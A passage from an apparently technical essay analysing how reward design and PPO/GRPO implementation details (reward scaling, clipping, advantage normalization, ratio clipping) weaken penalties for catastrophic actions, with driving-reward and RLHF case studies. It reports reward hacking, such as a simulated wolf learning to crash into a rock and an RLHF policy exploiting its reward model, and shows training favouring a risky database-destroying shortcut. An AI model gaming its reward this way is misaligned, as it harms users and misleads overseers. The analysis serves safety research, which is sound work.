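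One possible correction is to give every ending a deliberately low value, as *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) proposes. The agent then treats every ending as a fatal failure. It also keeps exploring after it succeeds, which is acceptable under the proposal as a way to find better solutions.

An imperfect learner made this mistake in a well-known case from a simple game. ChinAI's *The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game* describes a simulated wolf that received +10 for catching a sheep, −1 for hitting a rock and −0.1 for every second of delay. After many rounds of training, the wolf learned to end its life by running into the rock.

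Hitting the rock carries the same penalty as ten seconds of failed hunting, so it was a sensible choice for a wolf that hardly ever caught anything. But a better policy was available. If a chase lasts 20 seconds, hunting scores higher on average than hitting the rock once the wolf has better than a 10% chance of a catch. At exactly 10%, the expected score is 10 × 0.1 − 2 = −1, the same as for the rock. By hitting the rock, the wolf missed the practice that would have made it a better hunter.

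### The crash rates that driving rewards accept

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied this kind of reasoning to reward functions that researchers had used to train simulated self-driving cars. They examined ten papers closely. For the nine that gave enough information, they estimated the total reward each function would give to three trips: one that reaches the destination, one that goes well until the car crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked.

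People would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash. Seven of the nine reward functions rank the crash above staying parked. The table gives four examples, from papers published between 2018 and 2020 by Isele, Cai, Wang, Toromanoff and their colleagues.

| Reward function | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isele | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Cai | −2342 | −120 | −31.4 |
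| Wang | 174.8 | −3711.2 | 549.6 |
| Toromanoff | 599 | 25 | 1200 |

Wang's reward function subtracts 50 for a collision and also 50 for running out of time, so any difference between the two failures comes from the other reward terms. A parked car is penalized every second for missing its target speed until time runs out, so parking earns a far lower total reward than crashing.

Toromanoff's reward function keeps the reward at each step between −1 and +1. A car at the right speed and position earns 1 every tenth of a second, so driving 500 metres at 30 km/h earns 600, while a crash subtracts 1. A crash also ends the episode, and the car's loss of future rewards gives it a real reason to avoid crashing. But running a red light or straying more than two metres from the path also subtracts 1 and ends the episode. The reward function therefore deters all these failures, but it penalises a collision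 no more than a drift out of lane.

The other two reward functions in the table rank the trips correctly, so Knox and colleagues calculated how much risk each would tolerate. Their method is the break-even formula, with parking as the safe action. Isele's agent has to cross an intersection. It pays 0.01 per step, loses 10 for a collision and gains 1 for getting across. The highest acceptable crash risk is

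(0.8 + 1)/(0.8 + 10.1) = 16.5%.

At that rate the car completes about five crossings for every crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so the car crashes once every 0.11 km.

Cai's reward function is the strictest of the nine, and its collision penalty rises with speed. The penalty at v metres per second is 1000 × (v² + 0.5), or about 2326 at the car's average speed of 1.35 metres per second. (Knox and colleagues report −515.71 for the whole crash trip, but their final result matches the −2342 that the formula gives.) The acceptable risk is still 3.8% on a trip of only 40 metres, or one collision every 1.02 km. This is because an agent that stays parked loses 120 points over the two-minute time limit. It would score almost 90 points more by arriving, which is enough to justify a small risk of the large penalty.

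For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 by multiplying the ordinary rate for that age group by 37. A car that crashes 2000 times as often as that driver would be acceptable under all nine reward functions, even Cai's, which is the strictest.

The exact figures depend on assumptions. The researchers had to guess the length of many trips, they ignored discounting, and one of the nine reward functions was for a racing game, where crashes matter less. They expect other reasonable assumptions to lead to the same conclusions, and a factor of 2000 leaves plenty of room for error. The figures describe what the rewards permit, not how often the trained cars crashed.

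Most of these teams chose a small crash penalty from the start rather than clipping a realistic one. A perfect optimizer would behave the same either way, because it responds only to the reward it receives. The small penalties probably resulted from how the teams designed their rewards. All eight teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car learned to drive acceptably.

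Designers have a good reason to keep the penalty small at first. If a beginner crashes on 30% of its trips and the reward makes driving worthwhile only when the crash risk is at most 0.1%, the agent correctly learns not to drive and never gets the practice it needs to improve. Knox and colleagues accept this objection but argue that the low penalty should be temporary. Training can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or the designers can raise the crash penalty gradually as the driving improves, until it reaches the level they would want on a real road.

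## Where does PPO lose the size of a loss?

Even if a designer sets a realistic penalty, the training software changes the number several times before it affects the policy. Most of these changes are missing from the published definition of PPO. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) identifies nine additions in OpenAI's standard PPO code, including reward scaling and reward clipping.

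As described earlier, a change can lose severity by creating a tie, by clipping single samples before averaging, or by capping the combined step.

The table follows four outcomes on the company server through the main changes. The batch holds 64 tasks: 56 successes, 6 harmless failures, one deleted file and one destroyed database. Each task counts as a single action.

| Stage | Success | Harmless failure | Deleted file | Destroyed database |
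|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | +1 | −1 | −10 | −1000 |
| Divided by a running spread of 10 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −1 | −100 |
| Clipped to ±10 | +0.1 | −0.1 | −1 | −10 |
| Minus the critic's prediction of 0.08 | +0.02 | −0.18 | −1.08 | −10.08 |
| Normalized across the batch | +0.15 | −0.005 | −0.72 | −7.88 |
| Normalized, with no clipping earlier | +0.13 | +0.11 | +0.04 | −7.94 |

The last row shows that removing the clip hardly changes the push away from destroying the database, because normalization limits that push anyway. But without the clip, deleting a file gets a small positive advantage in this batch, so training slightly encourages it instead of penalizing it. An unclipped loss had the same side effect in the report's first example.

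### Dividing by a running spread

The code keeps a running discounted sum of rewards,

R_t = γ × R_(t−1) + r_t,

where r_t is the latest reward and γ is the discount factor. It adds R_t to its running statistics and then divides the reward by σ, the standard deviation of all the sums so far. It does not subtract the mean, so the reward keeps its sign. If each task is one action and the sum restarts after every task, R_t is simply the reward.

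Suppose the assistant has finished 10,000 tasks, earning +1 on 90% of them and −1 on the rest, so the spread σ of its rewards is 0.6. A reward of −1000 then raises σ to about 10 before the reward is divided by it, so the scaled reward is −99.7. As with Pop-Art, n earlier samples limit the scaled size of the first large loss to about √n, here 100, so a far larger first loss would be scaled to almost the same size.

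The disaster raises σ, so a success that was scaled to 1/0.6 = 1.67 beforehand is scaled to 0.1 afterward. If σ stayed fixed, dividing by it would be a harmless rescaling.

According to the documentation for Gymnasium, a library of training environments, the library's version of this scaling depends on past experience and will be wrong if the policy has changed recently.

Engstrom and colleagues trained simulated walking robots with every combination of four of the nine additions switched on or off, retuning the learning rate each time. They needed three of these additions, including reward scaling, to reach the highest scores.

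### Clipping the scaled reward

The next step is

clip(r_t/σ, −c, c),

where Engstrom and colleagues report that c is usually 5 or 10. In the original points, the floor is therefore −c × σ, and it moves whenever σ does.

| Destroyed databases so far | Spread σ | Floor in original points, with c = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | −6 |
| 1 in 10,000 tasks | 10 | −100 |
| 1 in 100,000 tasks | 3.2 | −32 |
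| 1 in 1,000,000 tasks | 1.2 | −12 |

All losses beyond the floor receive the same clipped reward. If the assistant deletes a file before it has ever destroyed a database, the scaled reward is about −16 and the clipped reward is −10. When it later destroys the database, the clipped reward is −10 again. The floor also rises as disasters become rarer, so as an agent gets safer, its clipped reward gradually stops distinguishing serious failures from catastrophic ones.

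Because this step clips single samples, it can also reverse preferences. Suppose the assistant uses the earlier shortcut, which destroys the database once in 100 tries, for 1% of its tasks. Disasters then occur once in 10,000 tasks, and σ is about 10. Before clipping, the shortcut's scaled reward averages −0.90, and a harmless failure's averages −0.10. Clipping at c = 10 raises the shortcut's average to 0.099 − 0.100 = −0.001, and clipping at c = 5 raises it to +0.049. In both cases, the shortcut now scores higher than a harmless failure.

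Clipping shrinks the losses from common disasters much less than those from the rare disasters designers usually worry about. If the assistant used the shortcut for every task, σ would settle near 100 and the scaled loss would be about −10, which a clip at 10 barely changes. As a rule of thumb, when one kind of disaster accounts for most of the spread and happens in a fraction q of all tasks, its scaled reward is about −1/√q. A clip at 10 therefore affects only disasters rarer than one in 100, and a clip at 5 only those rarer than one in 25.

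It is hard to say how much this clip helps, because Engstrom and colleagues had the resources to run the full comparison on only four of the nine additions, and reward clipping was not one of them.

### Estimating the advantage

PPO implementations commonly use generalized advantage estimation. It starts from the critic's surprise at each step,

δ_t = r_t + γ × V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t),

where V(s) is the return that the critic predicts from situation s. The advantage adds up the present and later surprises with shrinking weights:

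A_t = δ_t + (γλ) × δ_(t+1) + (γλ)² × δ_(t+2) + …

The setting λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much a surprise affects the advantages of earlier actions. This calculation doesn't saturate, because doubling every reward and prediction doubles every advantage. But delay can weaken the signal from a disaster. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, typical values for robot tasks, a disaster's surprise counts for 54% of its size in the advantage of an action ten steps earlier and 5% for an action fifty steps earlier. If the assistant typed the fatal command fifty steps before the database failed, the command can receive most of the blame only after the critic learns to predict the disaster from the situations in between.

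Delay matters for language models when the software treats each token (a word or part of a word) as an action and gives the reward at the end. With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, a token 100 places before the end receives 0.6% of the final surprise directly. Setting λ to 1 removes this fading but makes the advantages noisier.

Many implementations also slow the critic down. Engstrom and colleagues give the critic's training loss as the larger of two squared errors,

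max[(V − target)², (clip(V, V_old − ε, V_old + ε) − target)²],

where V_old is the prediction before the update. Once a prediction has moved by ε toward a distant target, the clipped error is the larger one. It no longer depends on V, so the gradient vanishes. At ε = 0.2, the critic needs roughly 50 batches to move a prediction from 0 to −10, and 5000 to reach −1000. This caps the step rather than creating a tie, but it delays the most severe losses longest.

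### Normalizing the advantages in a batch

The software then subtracts the batch's mean advantage and divides by its standard deviation:

Â_i = (A_i − mean(A))/std(A).

Stable-Baselines3, a general-purpose reinforcement learning library, does this by default. Its documentation describes this as an undocumented change that OpenAI made to the original algorithm.

In a batch of N samples, no normalized advantage can be larger than √(N − 1). The proof needs only two facts: normalized values add up to zero, and their squares add up to N. If one value is z, the other N − 1 must add up to −z. Their squares are smallest when they share that total equally, which gives z²/(N − 1). So

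z² + z²/(N − 1) ≤ N,

which simplifies to z² ≤ N − 1. For N = 64, the limit is √63, or about 7.9. (Some software calculates the standard deviation with N − 1 in place of N, which lowers the limit very slightly, to 7.875.)

To see how quickly a loss reaches the limit, suppose the other 63 advantages have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Advantage of the worst outcome | After normalization | What a one-point difference elsewhere becomes |
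|---|---|---|
| −10 | −6.20 | 0.63 |
| −100 | −7.91 | 0.080 |
| −1000 | −7.94 | 0.0081 |

Making the disaster a hundred times worse strengthens the training signal against it by 28% and shrinks the signal from the rest of the batch by a factor of 78.

Normalization only shifts and rescales the values within a batch, so two failures in the same batch that differ in severity still differ afterwards. It also caps the whole batch's step, but the cap differs for every batch, and normalization shrinks batches that contain disasters the most.

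Suppose ten of the 64 tasks use the shortcut, with an advantage of +1 when it works and −1000 when it destroys the database. The other 54 use a safer method, with advantages split evenly between +1 and −1. The total push toward the shortcut is the sum of the normalized advantages of the ten shortcut tasks. It is +8.5 in the about 90% of batches with no disaster, and −6.7 in the about 9% with exactly one. The average over all batches is about +7, so training favours the shortcut even though its true average advantage is −9.01 and no stage has clipped anything.

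Batches large enough to contain several disasters fix this, as they do for any capped step. GRPO does the same calculation within each group of answers to one prompt, where N is usually much smaller.

### Clipping advantages can reverse a preference

Some implementations also clip each advantage to a fixed range, with the same danger as clipping each reward.

If the shortcut's advantage is +1 in 99% of cases and −1000 in 1%, its average is −9.01, but with a floor at −10 it becomes

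0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = +0.89.

To keep the right sign, the floor would have to lie below −99.

These figures apply to unnormalized advantages. After normalization, a floor of −10 has no effect in a batch of 64, because no value can fall below −7.9. That floor can take effect only in batches of more than 101 samples. A tighter floor, such as −1, would matter in small batches too.

### Ratio clipping

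PPO takes its name from an attempt to keep the new policy close, or proximal, to the old one. For each sampled action it calculates the ratio

ρ = (probability under the new policy)/(probability under the old policy),

which starts at 1. The algorithm then maximizes the average of

min[ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A].

The usual value of ε is 0.2. If the advantage A is positive, the expression stops growing once the action has become 20% more likely. If A is negative, the expression equals A × max(ρ, 0.8), which grows as the action becomes less likely until ρ reaches 0.8. Below that, it is constant and the sample's gradient is zero.

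The stopping point does not depend on the size of the advantage A. A sample with an advantage of −1000 produces a larger gradient than one with an advantage of −1 until the ratio reaches 0.8, so it may reach that point in fewer updates. Once either sample reaches it, that sample has no further effect in that batch.

If each batch lowers the action's probability by 20%, going from 10% to 0.1% takes

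ln(0.001/0.1)/ln(0.8) = 20.6,

or about 21 batches. Only batches that contain the action count, and they become scarce as it gets rarer. With 64 tasks per batch, the probability that a batch contains the action at all is 99.9% at the start and about 6% at the end. Reaching 0.1% would take about 80 batches in total, during which the assistant would take the action some 44 times. That is tolerable in a simulator and very expensive anywhere else.

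Ratio clipping belongs with the caps on the step because it preserves the sign of a batch's average advantage. Suppose a batch holds 100 attempts at the shortcut in the same situation, 99 with an advantage of +1 and one disaster with an advantage of −1000. All the attempts share one ratio, ρ. At the start, the total gradient is 99 − 1000 = −901, so the shortcut becomes less likely. Once ρ drops below 0.8, the disaster no longer contributes to the gradient and the 99 successes push the ratio back up, so it settles at 0.8. If the disaster's advantage were −100, the starting gradient would be only −1, but with enough training on that batch the ratio would still settle at 0.8.

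PPO's clipping can still move the policy in the wrong direction across small batches, as any cap on step size can. If nine batches without a disaster each multiply the shortcut's probability by 1.2, and one batch with a disaster multiplies it by 0.8, the probability rises by a factor of about 4.1 (1.2⁹ × 0.8).

An action's probability can change by more than 20% during an update despite clipping. All ratios equal 1 at the start, so the first gradient step is the same as without clipping, and a large step can carry the policy well past the boundary. Clipping then removes the sample's gradient but does not pull the policy back. Updates for other situations also change the probability through the shared network. Engstrom and colleagues measured the largest ratios during PPO training and found that they consistently exceeded the limit.

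They also found that PPO could do without ratio clipping. The table gives average final scores for three simulated robots. They tuned all versions, and the one without ratio clipping kept the other additions to the code.

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 3292 | 2513 | 806 |
| Without ratio clipping | 2867 | 2371 | 831 |
| Ratio clipping without the other additions | 2735 | 2142 | 674 |

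Scaling, clipping and the rest of the undocumented code deserve at least as much attention as PPO's clipped objective. But the evidence for this is average scores on tasks without rare disasters, so it doesn't show how any of these additions affects the training signal from a severe loss.

### Dual-clip PPO

Ordinary ratio clipping sets no lower limit on the term ρ × A when the advantage A is negative and the ratio ρ is large. This happens when training uses experience from an older policy. If that policy took a bad action with probability 0.1% and the current one takes it with probability 5%, the ratio is 50, and an advantage of −10 contributes −500.

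Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, met this problem while training agents for *Honor of Kings*, a multiplayer battle game. Their system gathered experience on thousands of processors at once, so many samples came from policies that differed considerably from the current one. Their remedy, dual-clip PPO, adds a lower limit when A is negative:

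max(min[ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A], c × A).

They set c to 3, so the contribution in the example becomes 3 × (−10) = −30 instead of −500. More importantly, the sample's gradient grows with ρ up to 3 but is zero above that, because the expression no longer depends on ρ.

This stops one stale sample from dominating an update, but it can also remove the signal from a rare disaster. It removes samples of bad actions that have become more than three times as likely since the software collected the data. Ordinary clipping already removes the gradient from successes whose ratio exceeds 1.2, so above a ratio of 3 the batch provides no gradient for that action in that situation, however severe the outcome was. A fresh sample from the current policy would restore the signal, because its ratio would start at 1, but the assistant would have to cause the disaster again.

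The game agents won 2096 of 2100 public matches against skilled players. Ye and colleagues credit dual-clip with making training converge, but it was not among the parts they removed to test what each contributed. The game also has little in common with the server, because their reward function subtracts 1 point when an agent is killed.

### Capping the gradient

The last stage acts on the gradient g of the whole batch. If its length ‖g‖ exceeds a limit m, the software shortens it:

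g × min(1, m/‖g‖).

In the code that Engstrom and colleagues examined, m is 0.5 and applies to the policy and critic gradients together. It limits only the size of the combined step, so the gradient keeps its direction.

The cap's effect depends on the earlier stages. If the software has normalized the advantages, batches with and without disasters already produce policy gradients of broadly similar size, and the cap removes little further information about severity. But the critic trains on returns rather than normalized advantages, so a disaster can still give it a very large gradient. When the policy and critic share one cap, as they did for the network defenders described earlier, the critic's gradient can make up most of the update.

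### What clipping did for language models

Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, tested many of these devices on a 7-billion-parameter model, mostly with Chinese data. Under plain PPO, the model learned to exploit the reward model that scored its answers. Its scores kept rising, but the answers became longer and more repetitive in style, and human and GPT-4 judges did not find them better.

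Dividing rewards by a running spread, which had helped the walking robots, made no visible difference. The researchers then normalized each score and clipped it,

clip((r − mean(r))/σ, −δ, δ),

and training became more stable. Strict clipping of advantages had a similar effect. They recommended working on the reward, since advantage clipping was more sensitive to the chosen range.

One of their settings, δ = 0.3, was very tight. If the scores followed a bell curve, 76% of answers would lie outside the range, split evenly between the floor and the ceiling. An answer only a third of a standard deviation below average would get the same reward as the worst answer the model ever gave. Even at this setting, the warning signs of exploitation kept climbing, and the researchers expected the same collapse in a longer run.

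Wider clipping ranges let the policy change more and eventually reached higher scores, but higher scores did not mean better answers. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a relaxed clip was preferable, combined with other restraints. The most useful restraint was a penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's word probabilities have moved from those of the original model. Their final recipe clips the normalized reward and then subtracts this penalty. Answers clipped to the same minimum therefore differ in reward only by the penalty, so training favours whichever bad answer the original model was more likely to give.

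The full recipe worked well by ordinary standards. On English prompts designed to test harmlessness, human judges preferred the trained model's answer 62% of the time and the starting model's 5%. But that comparison measures how often an answer is better and gives no extra weight to a terrible one. The researchers wanted to stop exploitation that consisted of answers with undeservedly high scores, which is a good argument for a ceiling. Because the clip was symmetrical, it also imposed a floor, and they did not test a ceiling alone.

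### Defaults in current libraries

Whether training uses the full size of a penalty can depend on which library the engineer installs. The clearest case is OpenRLHF, an open-source library for training language models. According to its *RL Training Guide* for version 0.10.2, the software by default limits raw rewards to between −10 and 10 before it calculates advantages. With this default, the server example's reward function would give deleting a file and destroying a database the same reward, −10, and the shortcut would have an average reward of +0.89.

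Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* lists no settings for clipping rewards or advantages, and reward normalization is off by default. The penalty of −1000 would reach the advantage calculation intact, but the critic would be slow to learn it because its predictions have a clip range of 0.2. Hugging Face now classes this trainer as experimental.

General-purpose libraries tend to make reward clipping a separate component. PyTorch's *RewardClipping* is an add-on with no preset limits. Stable-Baselines3 offers a wrapper that normalizes rewards by default and has an adjustable clip. The library's PPO code normalizes advantages with or without the wrapper, and its default batch size is 64, so the limit of 7.9 applies under the default settings.

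The libraries' settings for the later stages are more uniform. OpenRLHF, Hugging Face and Stable-Baselines3 all set the ratio clip at 0.2. *Config Explanation*, the 2026 guide to verl, another language model library, gives the same value. The cap on the gradient's length is 0.5 in Stable-Baselines3 and 1.0 in verl and Hugging Face's trainer. Dual-clip is an option in OpenRLHF, typically with a limit of 3, and an earlier page of verl's documentation gives 3.0 as the default.

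How often the ratio clip takes effect depends on how many updates the trainer makes with each batch of answers. By default, verl collects answers to 1024 prompts, divides them into four parts and makes one update with each. At the first update every ratio is still 1, so the clip has no effect. At the other three, the ratios differ from 1 only because of the earlier updates. The learning rate and the gradient cap are then the main limits on the size of the step. Hugging Face's trainer goes over each batch four times, so the clip can take effect more often.

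Engineers can easily reverse some of these losses in OpenRLHF by widening the reward range, not dividing advantages by their spread, and setting the lower ratio limit separately from the upper one. If the lower limit allowed an action's probability to halve in each batch, reducing it from 10% to 0.1% would take 7 batches containing that action instead of 21. But widening the reward range alone would bring back the problem in the last row of the first table, where one enormous penalty made deleting a file look acceptable.

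## What do pass/fail rewards and group normalization do to severity?

GRPO has no critic. In a group of G answers to one prompt, the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r))/std(r),

which is PPO's batch normalization applied to a group of usually only 4 to 16 answers. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage.

### Three groups of eight attempts

Suppose the company's assistant attempts the same server task eight times and fails every time. Under a pass/fail reward, each attempt scores 0. Every score equals the group mean, so every advantage is 0. Even if one attempt destroyed the production database, the rewards from this group don't change the policy.

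Now suppose the designers add a penalty for harm. Seven attempts score 0 and one scores −x. The mean is −x/8 and the spread is √7 × x/8, so the harmful attempt gets

(−x + x/8)/(√7 × x/8) = −7/√7 = −2.65.

The penalty size x cancels out in the normalization, so deleting a file (−10) and destroying the database (−1000) both get −2.65, as would an untidy log entry (−0.01). The other seven attempts get +0.38 each.

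A group with a wider mix of outcomes has a different problem. The last column shows the same group with a reward floor of −1.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage | Advantage with floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (four attempts) | +1 | +0.40 | +0.90 |
| Neutral (two attempts) | 0 | +0.36 | −0.30 |
| Merely bad | −1 | +0.33 | −1.51 |
| Disaster | −100 | −2.65 | −1.51 |

As in the PPO batch without clipping, the disaster lowers the mean so far (here to −12.1) that the bad attempt gets a positive advantage. In this group, that advantage is almost as large as a good attempt's. The floor prevents this but gives the bad attempt the same signal as the disaster.

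### How much risk group normalization accepts

Because x cancels, training also favors different risks. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes question-answering models that decline so often that a group rarely contains more than one real answer. That answer's advantage is +√(G − 1) if its reward is positive and −√(G − 1) if its reward is negative, regardless of the reward's size. Every penalty therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1, and training encourages answering whenever a right answer is more likely than a wrong one.

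The same arithmetic applies to the assistant's shortcut, which destroys the database once in 100 tries. If the other seven attempts decline the task and score 0, a lone shortcut gets +2.65 when it works and −2.65 when it doesn't. That averages +2.59, although the shortcut's true average reward is −9.01. Training would favor the shortcut at any failure rate below 50%, even though the reward here has no floor. An ideal agent accepts the same risk when the reward has a floor of −1.

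Group normalization can allow even more risk than the floor does. Suppose the other seven attempts take a slower route worth +0.9. A successful shortcut scores only 0.1 more, but dividing by the tiny spread turns that gain into +2.65 again. The risk limit stays at 50%, whereas the ideal agent with a floor of −1 refuses any risk above 5%. This assumes the seven slower attempts all score exactly the same. If their scores vary, the spread is larger and the small gain counts for less relative to the disaster.

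### Normalizing each reward separately

Designers often add several rewards together before GRPO normalizes the total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, showed that this makes different results look identical. Take two answers to a prompt and two pass/fail rewards, one for a correct answer and one for the right format. If one answer earns neither reward and the other earns one, the totals are (0, 1). If the other earns both, they are (0, 2). GRPO gives both pairs the advantages (−0.71, +0.71). (The figures are 0.71 and not 1 because the spread here uses G − 1 in place of G.)

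The GDPO method normalizes each reward within the group first and then adds the results. The pair (0, 1) still gives ±0.71, but (0, 2) gives ±1.41. GDPO then normalizes these sums across the batch so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards.

GDPO was tested on models learning to call software tools, with one reward for the right call and another for the right format. The table shows averages over five runs for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

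| Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| GRPO without dividing by the spread | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |

GDPO's gains over GRPO were smaller for a 3-billion-parameter model, at 1.7 points in accuracy and 0.6 in format. In mathematics, the second reward was for staying within 4000 tokens. On AIME, a hard competition, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GDPO solved 53.1% of problems and ran over the limit on 0.2%. With GRPO, it solved 50.2% and ran over on 2.1%. The untrained model solved more, 55.4%, but ran over the limit 85.6% of the time. In programming, with a third reward for code that runs without errors, GDPO reduced the share of faulty programs on one benchmark from 3.9% to 2.5% at the same pass rate.

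The third row of the table shows a simpler remedy, subtracting the group mean without dividing by the spread. This restores severity to the lone penalty. In a group of eight, a penalty of −x among seven zeros becomes −7x/8, which is −8.75 for the deleted file and −875 for the database. It also separates (0, 1), which becomes ±0.5, from (0, 2), which becomes ±1. But the model never learned the format. One possible reason is that the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. Dividing by the spread enlarges the format signal in groups where only the format differs, and without that division, larger differences in correctness can outweigh it.

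*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also drops the division, but because it amplifies noise when rewards are finely graded. If eight stories all score between 0.500 and 0.501, the division turns those meaningless differences into full-sized advantages.

None of these experiments included a severe penalty, but the mixed group of eight shows how each method would treat one. For GDPO, suppose the designers split the reward into a task reward (1 for the good attempts, 0 for the rest) and a harm reward (−1 for the bad attempt, −100 for the disaster, 0 for the rest). The GDPO figures leave out the last step, which only rescales them.

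| Attempt | GRPO | Without dividing | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | +0.40 | +13.1 | +1.38 |
| Neutral | +0.36 | +12.1 | −0.62 |
| Merely bad | +0.33 | +11.1 | −0.65 |
| Disaster | −2.65 | −87.9 | −3.65 |

Without the division, the bad attempt still gets a positive advantage, because the disaster still lowers the mean. GDPO corrects this, since the disaster no longer affects the comparison of task rewards. But it hardly separates the bad attempt from the neutral ones. The x also still cancels within the harm reward, so a lone deleted file and a lone destroyed database would each get −2.65 from it. A larger weight on harm doesn't help, because it multiplies the normalized number and so strengthens every lone penalty equally.

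Adjusting weights was also unreliable in the experiments. Lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the length limit by at most 1.3 percentage points. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better, raising GDPO's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%. A designer could likewise reward the assistant for finishing a task only if it harmed nothing. That would remove the incentive to cause harm for the sake of success, but the assistant would receive 0 whether it destroyed a file or a database to finish the task.

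In the one reported failure, Verma (*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, 2026) normalized five rewards separately while training a search agent, and none of four versions beat simply adding the rewards together. Verma thinks the separate signals partly cancelled because the rewards rose and fell together. The evidence is thin, since one run was unstable, another ran out of memory, and the book gives few measurements.

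### When every answer fails

Groups with no variation are common under pass/fail rewards. If each answer is right with probability p, all G answers get the same score with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

For p = 0.25 and G = 4, the formula gives 32% of groups with no variation in reward. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, logged 800 groups of four while training a 9-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, and 69% had no variation. The answers were all wrong in 55% of groups and all right in 14.5%. The rate is higher than the formula's because the model nearly always solves some problems and almost never solves others.

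The proposed remedy is to ignore the group and give every correct answer +1 and every wrong one −1. After 200 training steps with these fixed rewards, the model solved 73.8% of the test problems, compared with 28.4% under group normalization and 25.5% before training. Most of the gap came from the small groups used in that comparison. With eight answers per group, fixed rewards scored 85.8% and group normalization 81.7%.

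Lowering the probability of wrong answers helps because probabilities must add up to one, so some of the lost probability goes to right answers. But every failure gets the same −1. If a prompt has no successful answer, like the one where a full disk forces the assistant to delete something, the updates average out to zero. Lowering the probability of one failure raises the probability of the others, and this is reversed when the others are sampled, so the assistant learns nothing about which deletion is worse.

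A popular alternative, which comes from a variant of GRPO called DAPO, keeps only groups with both correct and incorrect answers. *Grounding Multimodal Reasoning with Evidence-Ablated Negatives* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes and uses this rule. It saves computation, but it excludes a group of eight failures from the update even if one of them destroyed a database. The same paper adds extra wrong answers to some groups, obtained by hiding part of an image from the model. To keep training stable, it gives each added failure an advantage no larger in size than the smallest in the group. That is sensible for wrong answers about pictures, but it would weaken the training signal from a disaster added for the same purpose.

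Graded rewards make uniform groups rarer. In *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions about the heart. A second model checked each answer against a list of desired and undesired features. Under a pass/fail reward, even an answer with 92% of the available credit would have scored zero. Over 1000 training steps with six answers each, only 21 of the 6000 answers would have passed. Those 21 answers could belong to at most 21 groups, so at least 979 of the 1000 groups would have scored all zeros and taught the model nothing. Under the study's two graded rewards, 62.2% of the answers scored above zero.

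The pass/fail scores were calculated afterwards, on answers generated during training with other rewards. No model was trained on pass/fail rewards. The graded rewards raised accuracy on a separate test from 36.2% to about 50%. Two other graded schemes reached only 39.6% and 41.2%, so grading alone doesn't explain the gain.

The successful rewards also have a floor. One of them starts from

max(0, s − 0.5 × h),

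where s is the share of desired points earned and h is the share of possible harm points incurred. An answer with nothing good or bad in it scores 0. So does one that earns half the desired points and commits every listed harm, because 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. The 37.8% of answers that scored zero could therefore include both useless advice and dangerous advice. A clinician who reviewed 56 answers from the best model judged that eight of them could cause serious or life-threatening harm if a patient acted on them. Without a similar review of the untrained model, this doesn't show whether training made such answers more or less common.

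### Failed answers with a positive advantage

Failures also get positive advantages in real training, like the merely bad attempt that gets +0.33. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang et al., 2025) examined a batch from an early stage of GRPO training and found that 18% of the answers were failures with a positive advantage. The model rated two candidate solutions to a problem. Its reward was 1 or 0.5 for rating the correct one higher, −1 for a tie or a moderate mistake, and −2 for a confident mistake. In one group the mean reward was −1.125, so an answer that moderately preferred the wrong solution had an advantage of −1 + 1.125 = +0.125 before any division by the spread.

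CoRPO replaces the group mean with the larger of the mean and a threshold for acceptable answers, here 0. The same answer then gets −1, and a confident mistake gets −2. While the group's mean stays below the threshold, each failure's advantage equals its reward, so penalties of −10 and −1000 would keep their full sizes. They lose them if the software then divides by the group's standard deviation, because a single −x among seven zeros gets −8/√7 = −3.02 for any positive x.

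Encouraging the lesser of two failures is sometimes right. If the assistant must delete either a file or a database, its designers want deleting the file to become more likely. Subtracting a fixed threshold from every reward also achieves this, because subtracting a constant leaves the average gradient unchanged. The group mean is more harmful when a better option exists but the sample happens to contain few examples of it.

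The measured benefits of CoRPO are small and mixed. The table shows average accuracy over 16 tries per problem.

| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Programming | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Programming | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Programming | 47.0% | 47.2% |

CoRPO scored worse on the kind of problem used in training and slightly better on the other kind. Every mistake counts the same in these scores, so they don't show whether confident mistakes became rarer.

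### Why pass/fail grading rewards guessing

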